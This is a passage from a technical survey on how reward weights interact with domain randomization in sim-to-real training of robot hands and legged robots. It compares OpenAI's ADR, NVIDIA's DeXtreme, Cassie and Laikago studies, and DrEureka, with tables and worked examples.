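| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Simulation, mean | Real hand, mean | Real hand, median |
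|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 13.78 days | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, Small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, Medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, Large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | Months | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | Months | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained with manual ranges and ADR Large, because both had the same reward, network and computing power, and almost the same training time. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, where the test used the ranges it had trained on. On the real hand, ADR Large reached five times as many goals and took about 4.5 seconds per goal, compared with 32 for the manual policy. The gap is large even for ten trials, since the worst ADR Large run reached 2 goals and most of the manual runs reached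 1 or none.

The manual ranges might have done better with more tuning. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy, its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0 goals, presumably because the hand had changed. The comparison therefore shows only that ADR did much better than manual ranges that nobody had retuned for the new hardware.

ADR XXL is harder to interpret because Akkaya and colleagues trained it for months with more computing power and changed the network, simulator and settings along the way. Its 32 goals therefore can't be credited to wider ranges alone.

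A separate experiment, run only in simulation, tested whether the gradual widening of the ranges mattered or only the final ranges. It compared a normal ADR run with policies trained from scratch with the ranges fixed at the Small, Medium, Large or XL level. All the policies had the same reward and training time. The ADR run reached high scores much sooner than the others, and wider fixed ranges made learning slower.

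The result is relevant to reward terms that help a policy learn, such as Cassie's reward for standing on one foot. Starting with one easy simulator may help in a similar way, because the policy can already reach goals and earn their bonuses by the time the simulators get harder. Akkaya and colleagues think that training from scratch may become impossible if the task is hard enough and the randomization ranges are wide enough. An engineer who uses very wide fixed ranges might then need reward terms that ADR does not. Akkaya and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the reward the same throughout.

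### The Rubik's cube

For the Rubik's cube, existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy carried out the moves. Each goal was to turn the top face by 90° or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. The reward had the same three terms, with d now measuring the distance to the desired position of the cube and its faces.

Akkaya and colleagues used the same sequence of 43 goals, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips, in every trial. Completing it is as hard as solving a badly scrambled cube. They ran each policy ten times and counted 22 goals as half of the sequence.

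| Policy | Entropy | Mean goals | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | −0.569 at most | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | 0.467 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | 0.479 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL, cameras only | 0.479 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The first four rows are for a cube with built-in sensors for the face angles. For the best row, OpenAI reported a success rate of 60% on scrambles that take 15 face turns to undo and 20% on the hardest ones, or six and two successes in ten trials.

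At equal training time, the policy trained with ADR reached only two more goals on average than the one trained with manual ranges, and neither completed half the sequence. The policies that could solve the cube had months of extra training, some of it with different networks and settings, for a total of about 13,000 years of simulated experience. These results show that a policy can learn a very demanding task without effort or smoothness penalties, but they provide little evidence of how much the ranges contributed.

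The policies also had memory, which they used to identify the simulator's settings. Given the policy's internal state, a small network correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average in over 80% of cases. In simulation, the average flip took about 1.6 seconds less once the policy had adapted to the cube. A policy that adapts this well could keep exploits that work only in some simulators, though Akkaya and colleagues did not look for any.

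### What else kept the hand gentle

The reward had no term for effort or smoothness, but other parts of the system limited both. The first was the form of the commands. For each of 20 joints or coupled pairs of joints, the policy chose one of 11 possible changes in position, measured from where the joint was at that moment. The simulated torque was

torque = P × (sₜ + a − s)

where sₜ is the joint angle when the policy issued the command a, s is the angle now, and P is a constant. If an object blocks the finger, s stays equal to sₜ and the torque is P × a. The policy can't exceed P times the largest allowed change, however long it pushes. With a command that names an absolute position, the policy could ask for the far end of the joint's range. If the largest change is 0.2 radians and the far end is 1.6 radians away, the absolute command produces eight times the torque.

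Andrychowicz and colleagues also passed the commands through a moving average, both in simulation and on the robot, because abrupt changes could damage the hand. This filter has some of the effect of an action-rate penalty but isn't part of the reward. Akkaya and colleagues describe their action space as unchanged, so they presumably kept the filter.

Finally, Akkaya and colleagues manually set each motor's torque limit as low as they could while the robot hand still reached a series of commanded positions reliably. This manual tuning prevented breakage better than their automated methods did. An engineer copying the design would need these limits as well as the three-term reward.

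Even with restrained commands, broken parts repeatedly interrupted the 2018 experiments, most often at the wrist joint that carries the heaviest load. For the Rubik's cube, the team had the hand rebuilt to last longer. A larger wrist pulley more than tripled the life of one tendon, and new tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. Breakage alone doesn't show that the reward needed an effort penalty, because a fragile hand may break under any policy that runs for hours. But the success counts can't show that the penalty was unnecessary, either.

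### DeXtreme's penalties

Three years later, a team at the chip maker NVIDIA combined ADR with penalties. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, trained an Allegro Hand, a cheaper hand with four fingers and 16 motorized joints, to reorient a cube. Their reward has six terms:

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the target orientation | 1/(d + 0.1) | 1 |
| Distance of the cube from its place in the hand | Distance | −10 |
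| Size of the action | Squared | −0.001 |
| Change in the joint targets | Squared | −0.25 |
| Joint speed | Squared | −0.003 |
| Reaching the goal | Bonus when d is below 0.1 | 250 |

The weights on action size, target changes and joint speed are also misleading on their own. If all 16 joints move at 3 radians per second and their targets change by 0.1 radians at each of the 30 steps per second, the speed penalty is 0.43 per step and the target-change penalty is 0.04. The penalty on action size is at most 0.016 if actions lie between −1 and 1. The speed penalty is by far the largest, although its weight is 80 times smaller than the weight on target changes. Over one second, the three penalties together subtract about 15 points, or 6% of the goal bonus.

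The bonus is large partly because the first term rewards the policy at every step for being near the target. A hand that held the cube just outside the goal tolerance would earn 5 points per step, and the bonus equals 50 steps of this. OpenAI's reward gives points only for progress, so waiting near the target earns nothing and a much smaller bonus is enough.

Like OpenAI, Handa and colleagues filtered the commands. At the end of training, each joint target was 15% new command and 85% previous target. On the real hand, they lowered the new command's share to 10% to keep the hand from breaking and the motor cables from burning. At that setting, a command that switches sign at every step keeps only about 5% of its size. They credit the filter, not the penalties, with making the policies gentle. Some cables burned anyway, and they had to rest the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials.

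Handa and colleagues' version of ADR widened a parameter's range when the policy reached more than 20 goals at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the policy reached fewer than 5. It also used a separate step size for each parameter. The cube's friction range grew from 0.3 to 0.9 times the default to 0.01 to 1.6 times. The maximum delay before a command took effect grew from zero to 1.5 steps, or 50 ms. Because they used both a wide random delay and a penalty on changing targets, their project doesn't show whether the delay could have replaced the penalty.

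Policies trained with ADR and policies trained with manually tuned ranges were each tested on the real hand on three different days, with ten trials a day. The ADR policies averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 consecutive goals, and the manual ones 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. The medians were closer, since a few very long runs, including one of 112 goals, raised the ADR averages. The manual policies sometimes got stuck with the cube in one position, a problem the ADR policies overcame.

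Handa and colleagues also observed informally, without measuring it, that their best policy with manual ranges moved slightly more naturally and smoothly than the ADR policy. This is the closest these projects come to direct evidence on whether ADR makes motion smoother, and it suggests the opposite. A hand that has to cope with almost frictionless cubes and delayed commands may need sudden corrections that are unnecessary in easier simulations.

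### Why one hand had penalties and the other didn't

The two projects differ in too many ways for a comparison of their rewards to settle much:

| | Akkaya and colleagues | Handa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Shadow, five fingers, tendons | Allegro, four fingers, motors at the joints |
| Simulator | MuJoCo | Isaac Gym |
| Commands | One of 11 changes from the current position | Any absolute joint position |
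| Commands per second | About 12 | 30 |
| Protection outside the reward | Low torque limits, probably a filter | Filter |
| Penalties on effort or speed | None | Three |

The action space seems the most likely reason for the difference. With absolute positions, a policy can make the target jump a long way in one step, and a faster control rate lets it reverse direction more often. A penalty on changing targets discourages both, whereas OpenAI's small relative steps already prevented the longest jumps.

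Switching NVIDIA's hand to relative commands might let it drop its penalties, but it could also make the hand perform worse. *EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of relative command in the DeXtreme task, and it did much worse than absolute positions. Each command was added to the previous target rather than to the joint's current position, so a blocked finger could still build up a distant target and a large torque. OpenAI's version might have done better.

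The simulator may also matter, because MuJoCo lets touching bodies press slightly into each other and Isaac Gym models contact differently. A rapid finger motion that gains reward in one might gain nothing in the other. Another possible reason for the penalties is that the Allegro Hand's cables burned during hard use. But Handa and colleagues did not say that either factor led them to add the penalties, and they published no ablation of the reward.

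Habit is a simpler explanation, since Handa and colleagues based their reward on an example that came with Isaac Gym. Many rewards for walking robots likewise took their foot terms from earlier code. The penalties may have been useful, or they may have done too little harm for anyone to remove them.

Some reward terms in later work are there to produce a preferred style of movement. *PTLD* (2026), which trains a hand to reorient objects by touch, rewards fingertip contact and a centred object, and adds terms to make the fingers move naturally. Andrychowicz and colleagues' earlier hand discovered several human grasps without such terms, but it often used the little finger where a person would use the index or middle finger. A designer who wants a particular style therefore can't rely on randomization to produce it.

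### Counting goals or counting reward

ADR needs a measure of success to decide when to widen a range, and the choice of measure determines how reward weights affect the randomization. Akkaya, Handa and their colleagues all counted the goals the policy reached. With that measure, a penalty can slow the widening only by changing what the hand does. If a large speed penalty makes the fingers move too gently to turn a heavy cube, the policy reaches fewer goals at the upper edge of the mass range, and that range stops growing.

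Suppose an engineer uses the total reward instead. With the three-term reward, a goal is worth about 6 points, so a threshold of 20 goals becomes 120 points. A policy that reaches 22 goals at an edge scores 132, and the range widens. The engineer then adds an effort penalty of 1 point per goal. If the hand moves exactly as before, it still reaches 22 goals, but the total drops to 110 and the range no longer widens. With a penalty of 4 points per goal, the same movement scores 44, which is below the lower threshold of 60, so the range shrinks.

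An engineer who uses total reward therefore has to reset the thresholds after every change to the weights. Otherwise, an ablation that removes a penalty also changes the randomization ranges, and the engineer can't tell which change affected the robot. Counting goals instead limits this problem to cases where the behaviour changes. For walking, which has no obvious goals to count, the engineer can measure the distance covered without a fall.

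Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, developed a method in which the total reward determines the randomization directly. They begin with a wide distribution p over simulators z, which may include impossible ones, and learn a better distribution p_φ by maximizing

E_{z∼p} [ J_z(π) log p_φ(z) ] − α D_KL(p ‖ p_φ)

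Here J_z(π) is the policy's expected total reward in simulator z. The first part makes high-reward simulators more likely. The second part measures how far p_φ has moved from p, and keeps p_φ from concentrating on a few easy simulators. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method began with torso sizes from −0.1 to 0.2 and settled on about 0.0015 to 0.09, which excludes the impossible negative sizes.

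Mozifian and colleagues standardize the total reward, J, by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Doubling every reward weight therefore has no effect, but changing one weight relative to the others does. Suppose a policy earns a task reward of 100 with 60 units of effort in simulator A, and 90 with 20 units in simulator B. Without an effort penalty, A has the higher total. With an effort weight of 0.5, the totals are 70 and 80, so the method shifts towards B although the policy has not changed. Mozifian and colleagues tested the method only on simulated robots and did not compare different reward weights.

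A later method, DORAEMON, goes back to counting successes. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) describes it as searching for the highest-entropy distribution at which the policy still succeeds with a chosen probability. ADR moves one edge at a time, whereas DORAEMON optimizes the whole distribution at once. The designer supplies a rule that marks each episode as a success or a failure. The penalty weights directly affect the distribution if this rule requires the total reward to exceed some value, but not if it depends on the task alone.

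Lowering the required probability of success makes policies less reliable in training but allows more varied simulators. This added variety sometimes produced policies that generalized better. DrEureka, which a later section covers, has a language model choose the randomization ranges instead.

Designers can also adapt the reward to the randomization. *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023), for example, limits how much reward the policy can earn in one step. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and the hand turns an object by 0.3 radians per step in an easy simulator and 0.05 in a hard one. Turning it faster in the easy simulator earns nothing more, so the policy can gain only by improving in the hard one. This reward has no terms for reaching the goal or dropping the object, which makes it even shorter than OpenAI's. But training starts with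 a longer reward that includes both terms and switches to the short one later, so the short reward may not be enough to learn the task from the beginning.

### Task reward alone

Better exploration can also reduce the number of terms a reward needs. Most reinforcement learning explores by adding independent random noise to each joint, which rarely moves the whole hand in a useful way. Gupta and colleagues instead added noise along directions in which human finger joints tend to move together, which they extracted from video of people using their hands. They left the commands themselves unchanged.

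In the DeXtreme task with automatic domain randomization (ADR), the exploration method reached 12.3 consecutive goals after 2 billion simulation steps, compared with 8.8 for ordinary noise, and its randomization ranges widened sooner. On a real Allegro Hand, it averaged 11.90 goals, compared with 8.45 for ordinary noise, over 40 trials per method. How fast ADR widens its ranges thus depends on exploration as well as on the reward, so if a policy gets stuck at narrow ranges, the reward weights aren't necessarily wrong.

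Gupta and colleagues also trained policies with the task reward alone in another benchmark, DexMachina, where two simulated hands must move an object as a human did in a demonstration. These trials did not use ADR or a physical robot. The full training set-up adds rewards for hand motion and contact, and a virtual controller that guides the object at first. With these aids, ordinary noise and the human-based noise performed about equally well in most cases. Without them, ordinary noise scored 0.46 for tracking a box with Allegro hands, and the human-based noise scored 0.80 (higher is better). In one typical run with ordinary noise, the hands never touched the box.

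The extra rewards in DexMachina guide the policy towards useful behaviour, so the experiment shows that better exploration can partly replace reward terms needed for learning. It is not evidence for dropping a penalty that protects the motors, because a hand that finds the right grasp sooner may still squeeze too hard.

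## When does heavy randomization call for more cautious weights?

Heavy randomization calls for heavier penalties on force and abrupt motion when a policy learns to survive the harder simulators by moving violently. But randomization can also make a policy timid, so that it moves slowly, crouches or stands still. Heavier penalties on effort would then make the problem worse and could stop the policy from moving at all. "Conservative" can describe either the timid policy or the heavy penalties, so the word obscures when heavier penalties help.

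### Why a policy may stop walking

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for completing a walk and 0 for standing still, and each attempt to walk incurs 0.6 points in penalties whether or not the robot falls. If it completes 90% of its walks, walking earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average. If wider ranges of friction and payload cut the success rate to 50%, walking earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the best policy is to stand still. Walking scores higher than standing still again only if the engineer lowers the penalties below 0.5.

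A bonus for staying upright makes this limit stricter. If the robot earns b for not falling, standing still earns b, and walking earns s(1 + b) − c, where s is the success rate and c the total penalty. Walking is better only if

c < s − (1 − s)b

With b = 0.5, the penalties can be as high as 0.85 at a 90% success rate, but only 0.25 at 50%.

An engineer can penalize standing still instead of lowering the other penalties. *CoRe-MoE* (2026), which trains a humanoid with moderate randomization, gives a bonus of 3 for staying alive and subtracts 0.5 when the robot barely moves despite a command to walk. In the example without a bonus, a penalty of 0.2 on standing still would make walking the better choice at a 50% success rate, and the penalties that protect the motors could stay the same.

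Success rates are also low at the start of training, whatever the randomization ranges, which is one reason to begin with light penalties. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) increases the penalties and the randomization ranges together as training progresses.

A real policy can also slow down instead of stopping. Suppose that walking at v metres per second earns v points if the robot stays up, and that the chance of falling is v/2.2. The average reward, v(1 − v/2.2), is highest at 1.1 m/s. If wider randomization ranges raise the chance of falling to v/1.8, the best speed drops to 0.9 m/s. This reward has no penalty to reduce, so the engineer would have to add a bonus of about 0.22 points per m/s to get back to 1.1 m/s.

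### The slower Laikago

The speeds in that example come from a real robot. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues trained the quadruped Laikago to trot with and without randomized physics. The top speed was 1.1 m/s without randomization and 0.9 m/s with it, both in simulation and on the robot.

The reward had no penalties, so heavy penalties can't explain the slowdown. It depended only on how closely the robot followed a rough reference gait, with weights of 0.4 for joint angles, 0.3 for body position and 0.3 for orientation. A robot that kept the right posture but lagged a metre behind the reference would lose about 0.19 of the 1 point available per step, whereas one that fell could lose reward on all three terms. A larger weight on position might therefore have restored some speed, but Xie and colleagues did not vary the weights.

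They conclude that randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings. The Laikago did not need it, since policies trained in a fixed simulator trotted and paced (moved the two legs on each side together) on the real robot. The robot carried 10 kg of extra mass while trotting and 8 kg while pacing, and tolerated a 16 ms delay in both gaits.

To test whether randomization was sufficient, the team made two design changes. One removed the body's velocity from the policy's inputs. The other raised the motor controller's gain from 40 to 160, which made the legs stiff. Either change caused transfer to the robot to fail, even when training varied mass, inertia, motor gain and delay.

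The table shows the largest disturbance that these altered policies survived in simulation, averaged over three policies per row.

| Policy | Physics in training | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Downhill slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, no velocity input | Fixed | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | 7° |
| Pace, no velocity input | Randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | 9° |
| Trot, stiff legs | Fixed | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | 5° |
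| Trot, stiff legs | Randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | 1° |

Training did not vary pushes or slopes. The randomized policies withstood weaker pushes, and the trotting ones also did worse downhill. They even tolerated less extra mass, although training had varied it. Only tolerance for delay clearly improved. The trotting results varied a lot between policies, so the pacing results are better evidence. All four rows come from designs that failed on the robot, so they don't show how much robustness a working design would lose with randomization.

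### A crouch that the reward allowed

A timid policy can also need a heavier weight if the reward only lightly penalizes the behaviour it has adopted. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained TRON 1, a two-legged robot with point feet that weighs about 19 kg, using either narrow or wide randomization ranges. The narrow ranges covered payloads up to 3 kg and friction from 0.4 to 1.2, while the wide ranges covered payloads up to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5. The team then tested the policies in a second simulator, once with a 15 kg payload and once on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

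The policies trained with wide ranges stayed up by crouching deeply and walking on their knees. Dai and colleagues wanted upright walking, so they counted every such trial as a failure.

Their reward penalized this posture only lightly. The height penalty is the squared distance from a target height of 0.65 m, so a body that hangs 30 cm too low loses 0.09 points per step. The robot loses another 0.25 for each body part other than a foot that touches the ground, or 0.5 for two knees. The total penalty is 0.59 points per step, compared with up to 3.25 for following the commands and keeping a foot on the ground, so a crouch that prevents falls earns more reward than it loses. A heavier height or contact penalty might have kept the robot upright or made it fall more often. The published results don't show which, because the team compared training methods rather than weights.

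A crouch can have other causes. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a comparison policy for the quadruped AlienGo crouched because an energy weight of 0.5 reduced joint effort too much. That crouch calls for a lighter energy weight, whereas TRON 1 may have needed a heavier posture weight. An engineer can retrain once with narrower randomization ranges and the same reward. If the robot then stands up, the ranges were at least part of the cause.

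### When survival takes violent motion

The clearest case of hard training conditions leading to an extra reward term comes from Cassie. Duan, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Vision-Based Bipedal Locomotion for Challenging Terrain*, gave the robot a depth camera and trained it mostly on blocks up to 40 cm high, ridges up to 60 cm high and stairs. They found that difficult terrain could produce fast leg swings, so they added a reward for gentle ones:

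0.05 · exp(−0.02 (‖ẍ_L‖ + ‖ẍ_R‖))

Here ẍ_L and ẍ_R are the accelerations of the left and right foot. The term adds 0.05 per step if neither foot accelerates, and about 0.018 if the two accelerations add up to 50 m/s². A second new term subtracts 5 points whenever the front of a foot hits the terrain, so one collision cancels the maximum acceleration reward from 100 steps, or two seconds.

Duan and colleagues describe the collision penalty and the acceleration term as important for transfer, but they ablated only the collision penalty. Without it, the policy succeeded about as often in simulation, but it climbed high steps by sliding its feet up the vertical face and hit the terrain much more often. They report that this policy did not transfer to the real robot. They randomized the robot's mass, joint damping, motor strength and delay during training, so the penalty was needed for transfer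 despite extensive randomization. The evidence for the acceleration term is weaker because it rests on what they saw during training.

In their experience, the mix of terrains did more to keep the gait from becoming aggressive than extra reward terms did, because stairs limit step length and ridges determine step height. Hard terrain can therefore restrict where the feet go while still encouraging the legs to move too fast.

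Random forces can also make a policy react more sharply. The earlier lean example shows why, if the sensor makes errors as well. Let f be a random push with variance s², and n a random sensor error with variance ν²:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·(x(t) + n(t)) + f(t)

A high gain k cancels a push quickly but also reacts to every sensor error. The average squared lean is

(s² + k²ν²) / (k(2 − k))

With ρ = s²/ν², it is smallest at

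k = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ) / 2

If pushes and sensor errors have the same variance, the best gain is 0.62. Making the training pushes twice as strong raises it to 0.83. The real robot may never meet such pushes, but the higher-gain controller still reacts to sensor errors. Its average squared change in command is about 2.3 times as large as with the lower gain.

In this example, an action-rate penalty solves the problem. Suppose training minimizes the squared lean plus w times the squared change in command. With the stronger pushes, a w of about 0.21 brings the best gain back to 0.62 and raises the average squared lean under those pushes by only 6%. Weaker training pushes would also restore the lower gain, without changing the weights.

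In *HiLo*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2025) at the robot maker Fourier trained the humanoid GR1 to imitate a human walk while random torques disturbed its joints, using the method of Campanaro and colleagues. They chose to limit the disturbance. The reward already contained a penalty of 0.5 times the squared change in command.

Zhang and colleagues report that stronger torques make the policy more robust but its commands less smooth and therefore harder for the motors to follow. They limited the torques to 10% of each motor's maximum torque. They published no smoothness measurements and did not try a heavier smoothness penalty with stronger torques, so it is unclear whether a different weight would have allowed a higher limit.

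Their ablation compared this simple scheme, which also included a random lag in the commands, with no randomization and with a more complex scheme that varied many physical parameters. They measured how often the simulated robot could follow the reference walk when they changed its link masses, the forces on it or its motor gains. The simple scheme handled moderate changes, and the complex scheme handled a wider range. But GR1 walked in reality with the simple scheme, so it did not need the extra robustness for that test, and stronger torques would have made the commands rougher for little benefit.

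Overexertion also appeared under the widest ranges in the DrEureka project, which the next section covers. But some violent motion comes from a flaw that every version of the simulator shares. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) penalizes braking power above 150 watts at the knees, because a policy could exploit how the simulator cuts off excessive torque and then trip the real robot's overcurrent protection. The project also widens its physical ranges late in training.

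### Narrower ranges and fewer parameters

Narrowing the ranges may help when wide ones make a policy timid or violent, but ranges can also be too narrow. Cha and colleagues compared three settings for the humanoid TOCABI in simulation. They varied friction and link masses by 20%, 40% or 60% either way, with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 15 ms, and scaled most of the other ranges similarly. At least on this robot, going too narrow did more harm than going too wide. The error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow ranges, 0.201 with the middle ones and 0.265 with the wide ones, while sideways and turning errors hardly changed.

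Better measurements make narrow randomization ranges safer. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to a Unitree Go2 quadruped carrying a 4.7 kg load. They recorded the real robot's movements, replayed the same commands in many simulators with different parameters, and kept the parameters that best matched the recording. They then chose new commands to reveal more about the parameters and repeated the process.

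The table gives each policy's error on the real robot, divided by the error of a policy trained with the unfitted model and ordinary randomization ranges. The training methods differ in the robot model and the ranges.

| Task | Unfitted model, wider ranges | Fitted model, ordinary ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.58 |
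| Following roll and pitch commands | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Wider randomization ranges hurt the jumps most, probably because a jump of a set length needs an exact push, and one push can't suit every mass and motor strength. The wider ranges did help with roll and pitch, but the fitted model was better on all four tasks.

System identification can also give a wrong value, and a narrow range around that value leaves the policy unprepared for the real one. Dai and colleagues used it for TRON 1's slippery floor and obtained a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25. The resulting policy failed every test on that floor. With the 15 kg payload, the same method succeeded 96% of the time.

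Engineers can also randomize fewer parameters. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, from 0 to 20 ms, the Laikago tolerated 32 ms of delay instead of 17, both in simulation and on hardware. Its actual delay was usually under 4 ms, so it didn't need the extra tolerance, but a robot with slower electronics might. Xie and colleagues recommend testing in simulation which errors make a policy fail, and randomizing only those parameters.

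Menlo's *Domain Randomization*, a guide to training the humanoid Asimov, follows a similar rule. It varies motor gains by 10% either way, and also varies friction, sensor errors and delays, with the delays matched to measured timing. It leaves body mass fixed at first because varying it broadly made early training less stable. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also advises measuring the important dynamics first when a task demands precision, then randomizing what remains uncertain.

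Some projects postpone the variation. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains humanoids on flat ground for the first half of training so that rough terrain doesn't spoil the human style of the motion, then adds uneven ground. When the ankles of a real Unitree G1 were too stiff, the team made the training terrain rougher, so more randomization can also correct unwanted behaviour. Neither *HuMBLE* nor Menlo's guide gives figures for the effect of these choices.

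### Policies that sense the conditions

A policy that can tell a heavy payload from a light one doesn't have to crouch under both. Dai and colleagues tested this by using Kumar and colleagues' method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, on the wide ranges that had led to the crouch. The table shows how often TRON 1 followed a ten-second command without failing, averaged over three training runs in simulation.

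| Training | 15 kg payload | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges with adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Learned simulator | 97% | 99% |

Adaptation removed most of the failures without narrowing the randomization ranges. However, the payload result varied widely between training runs, and the robot still adopted a somewhat cautious posture on the slippery floor. Adaptation to the robot's own body can be quick. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a quadruped policy infers its body parameters within half a second and performs almost as well as a policy that receives the true values.

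Cameras can similarly reduce the need for violent motion. Duan and colleagues compared several versions of a Cassie policy, and the one trained without a view of the terrain swung its legs most aggressively and had the lowest success rate. A blind robot has to swing its legs as if an obstacle might be anywhere. Before raising a penalty on leg acceleration, an engineer could therefore check whether the policy has the information it needs to move gently.

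The learned simulator in the table's last row largely replaces randomization. Dai and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the robot's next state and adjusted it with about 30 minutes of data from the target conditions. They then continued training the narrow-range policy inside this network, using the original reward plus one new penalty. On the real robot, the resulting policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and in all five on an oiled surface, whereas the narrow-range policy failed every trial.

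Training for one specific condition avoided the crouch, but it required a new penalty against simulator exploits, with a weight that engineers have to tune. The penalty applies where the network's predictions are uncertain and keeps the policy from exploiting the network's mistakes. In a separate simulated test on the slippery floor, the policy succeeded 94% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, 78% without the penalty and 60% with a weight of 10.

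## Should weights and randomization ranges be tuned together?

An engineer who changes the randomization ranges should recheck the reward weights, because a reward that works with one set of ranges can fail with another. In tests on a Unitree Go1 quadruped, the same reward produced an average speed of 1.66 m/s with well-chosen ranges and 0.09 m/s with badly chosen ones. There is much less evidence that searching over weights and ranges together works better than searching over one and then the other.

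### The joint problem

Write w for the reward weights, ρ for the distribution of simulators, and π(w, ρ) for the policy that training produces from them. The engineer wants the pair that maximizes

F_real(π(w, ρ))

where F_real measures performance on the physical robot independently of the weights, for example by the distance it covers in ten seconds.

The earlier motor example shows how tuning reward weights and randomization ranges separately can go wrong. Suppose the real robot works best with a gain of 0.8. One engineer keeps the simulator fixed and finds that an effort weight of 0.3125 gives this gain. Another leaves out the effort weight and gets the same gain from a motor-strength variance of 0.25. If they combine their settings, the gain falls to 0.68, because each setting alone already lowered the gain as much as the robot needed.

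Tuning in sequence avoids this mistake. For any variance up to 0.25, the second engineer can find an effort weight that brings the gain back to 0.8, and a joint search would find nothing better.

When weights and ranges are not interchangeable, tuning in sequence can get stuck. Suppose that the real robot reaches these speeds:

| | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Light penalties | 0 m/s, relies on a simulator exploit | 1.3 m/s |
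| Heavy penalties | 1.0 m/s | 0 m/s, stands still |

An engineer who starts with narrow ranges will choose heavy penalties. If the engineer then widens the ranges, the robot stops moving, so the engineer returns to narrow ranges and settles for 1.0 m/s. Reaching 1.3 m/s requires changing the ranges and penalties at the same time.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, derive a way to solve a problem of this kind with gradients. An inner loop trains a policy in simulation. An outer loop runs the policy in the real environment, then adjusts the simulator's dynamics and reward to improve real performance. To do this, it needs to know how the trained policy would change if one of these settings changed slightly. Let θ list the settings and φ the policy's parameters, and let g(φ, θ) be the training gradient, which is zero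 once training has converged. Then

dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ ∂g/∂θ

The method adjusted dynamics and reward together in two toy problems, a three-state system and a noisy linear system. In a third problem, with a quadcopter, it adjusted only mass and length. The quadcopter's mass started at half the true value and was still wrong when it settled, yet the policy became nearly optimal. In all three problems, a second simulation stood in for the real world. The method also tunes single values rather than ranges, so it is a proof of concept for joint tuning, not evidence that joint tuning beats tuning in sequence.

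### How DrEureka splits the problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had a language model, GPT-4, design both the reward and the ranges. The main task was to make a Go1 run forward at 2 m/s. They considered a simultaneous search too expensive and divided the work into three stages:

1. The language model writes several reward functions as code. Training in a simulator without randomization produces a policy for each, and the model uses the scores to write better versions.
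2. The best policy runs in simulators that each have one changed parameter, which shows how far that parameter can move before the policy fails.
3. The language model chooses randomization ranges within these limits. It does so 16 times independently, and training produces a new policy for each set of ranges, always with the same reward.

The first stage comes from Eureka, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. DrEureka adds safety instructions to the prompt. For the Go1, these specify a level torso at a height of 0.34 m, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. Ma and colleagues preferred this to adding penalties afterwards because a penalty that outweighs the other reward terms can make the policy too conservative.

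The final reward for the Go1 is a product instead of a sum:

r = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5‖g − g₀‖) · L · exp(−0.1‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖)

v is the forward speed and h is the torso height. g is the direction of gravity relative to the torso, and g₀ is its value when the torso is level. L is 1 if all joints are within their limits and 0 otherwise, and aₜ is the command.

The numbers in the exponents act as reward weights. A command change of size 1 lowers the reward by about 10% at any speed. A robot that stands still in the right posture receives e⁻² ≈ 0.14 per step, compared with 1 for a perfect run. Running would receive less reward than standing only if command changes exceeded a size of 20, so the smoothness factor is unlikely to discourage this policy from running.

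### From a search interval to a range

Ma and colleagues call the limits from the second stage the reward-aware physics prior. For the mass added to the robot, they searched from −10 to 10 kg, where negative values make the robot lighter. They ran the first-stage policy in simulation at each test value, with every other parameter at its default. A value was feasible if the policy still followed the target speed well enough. The feasible values ranged from −5 to 5 kg. Given these limits, the language model chose a range of −2 to 2 kg in one of its designs, to represent light payloads.

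The same design includes these ranges:

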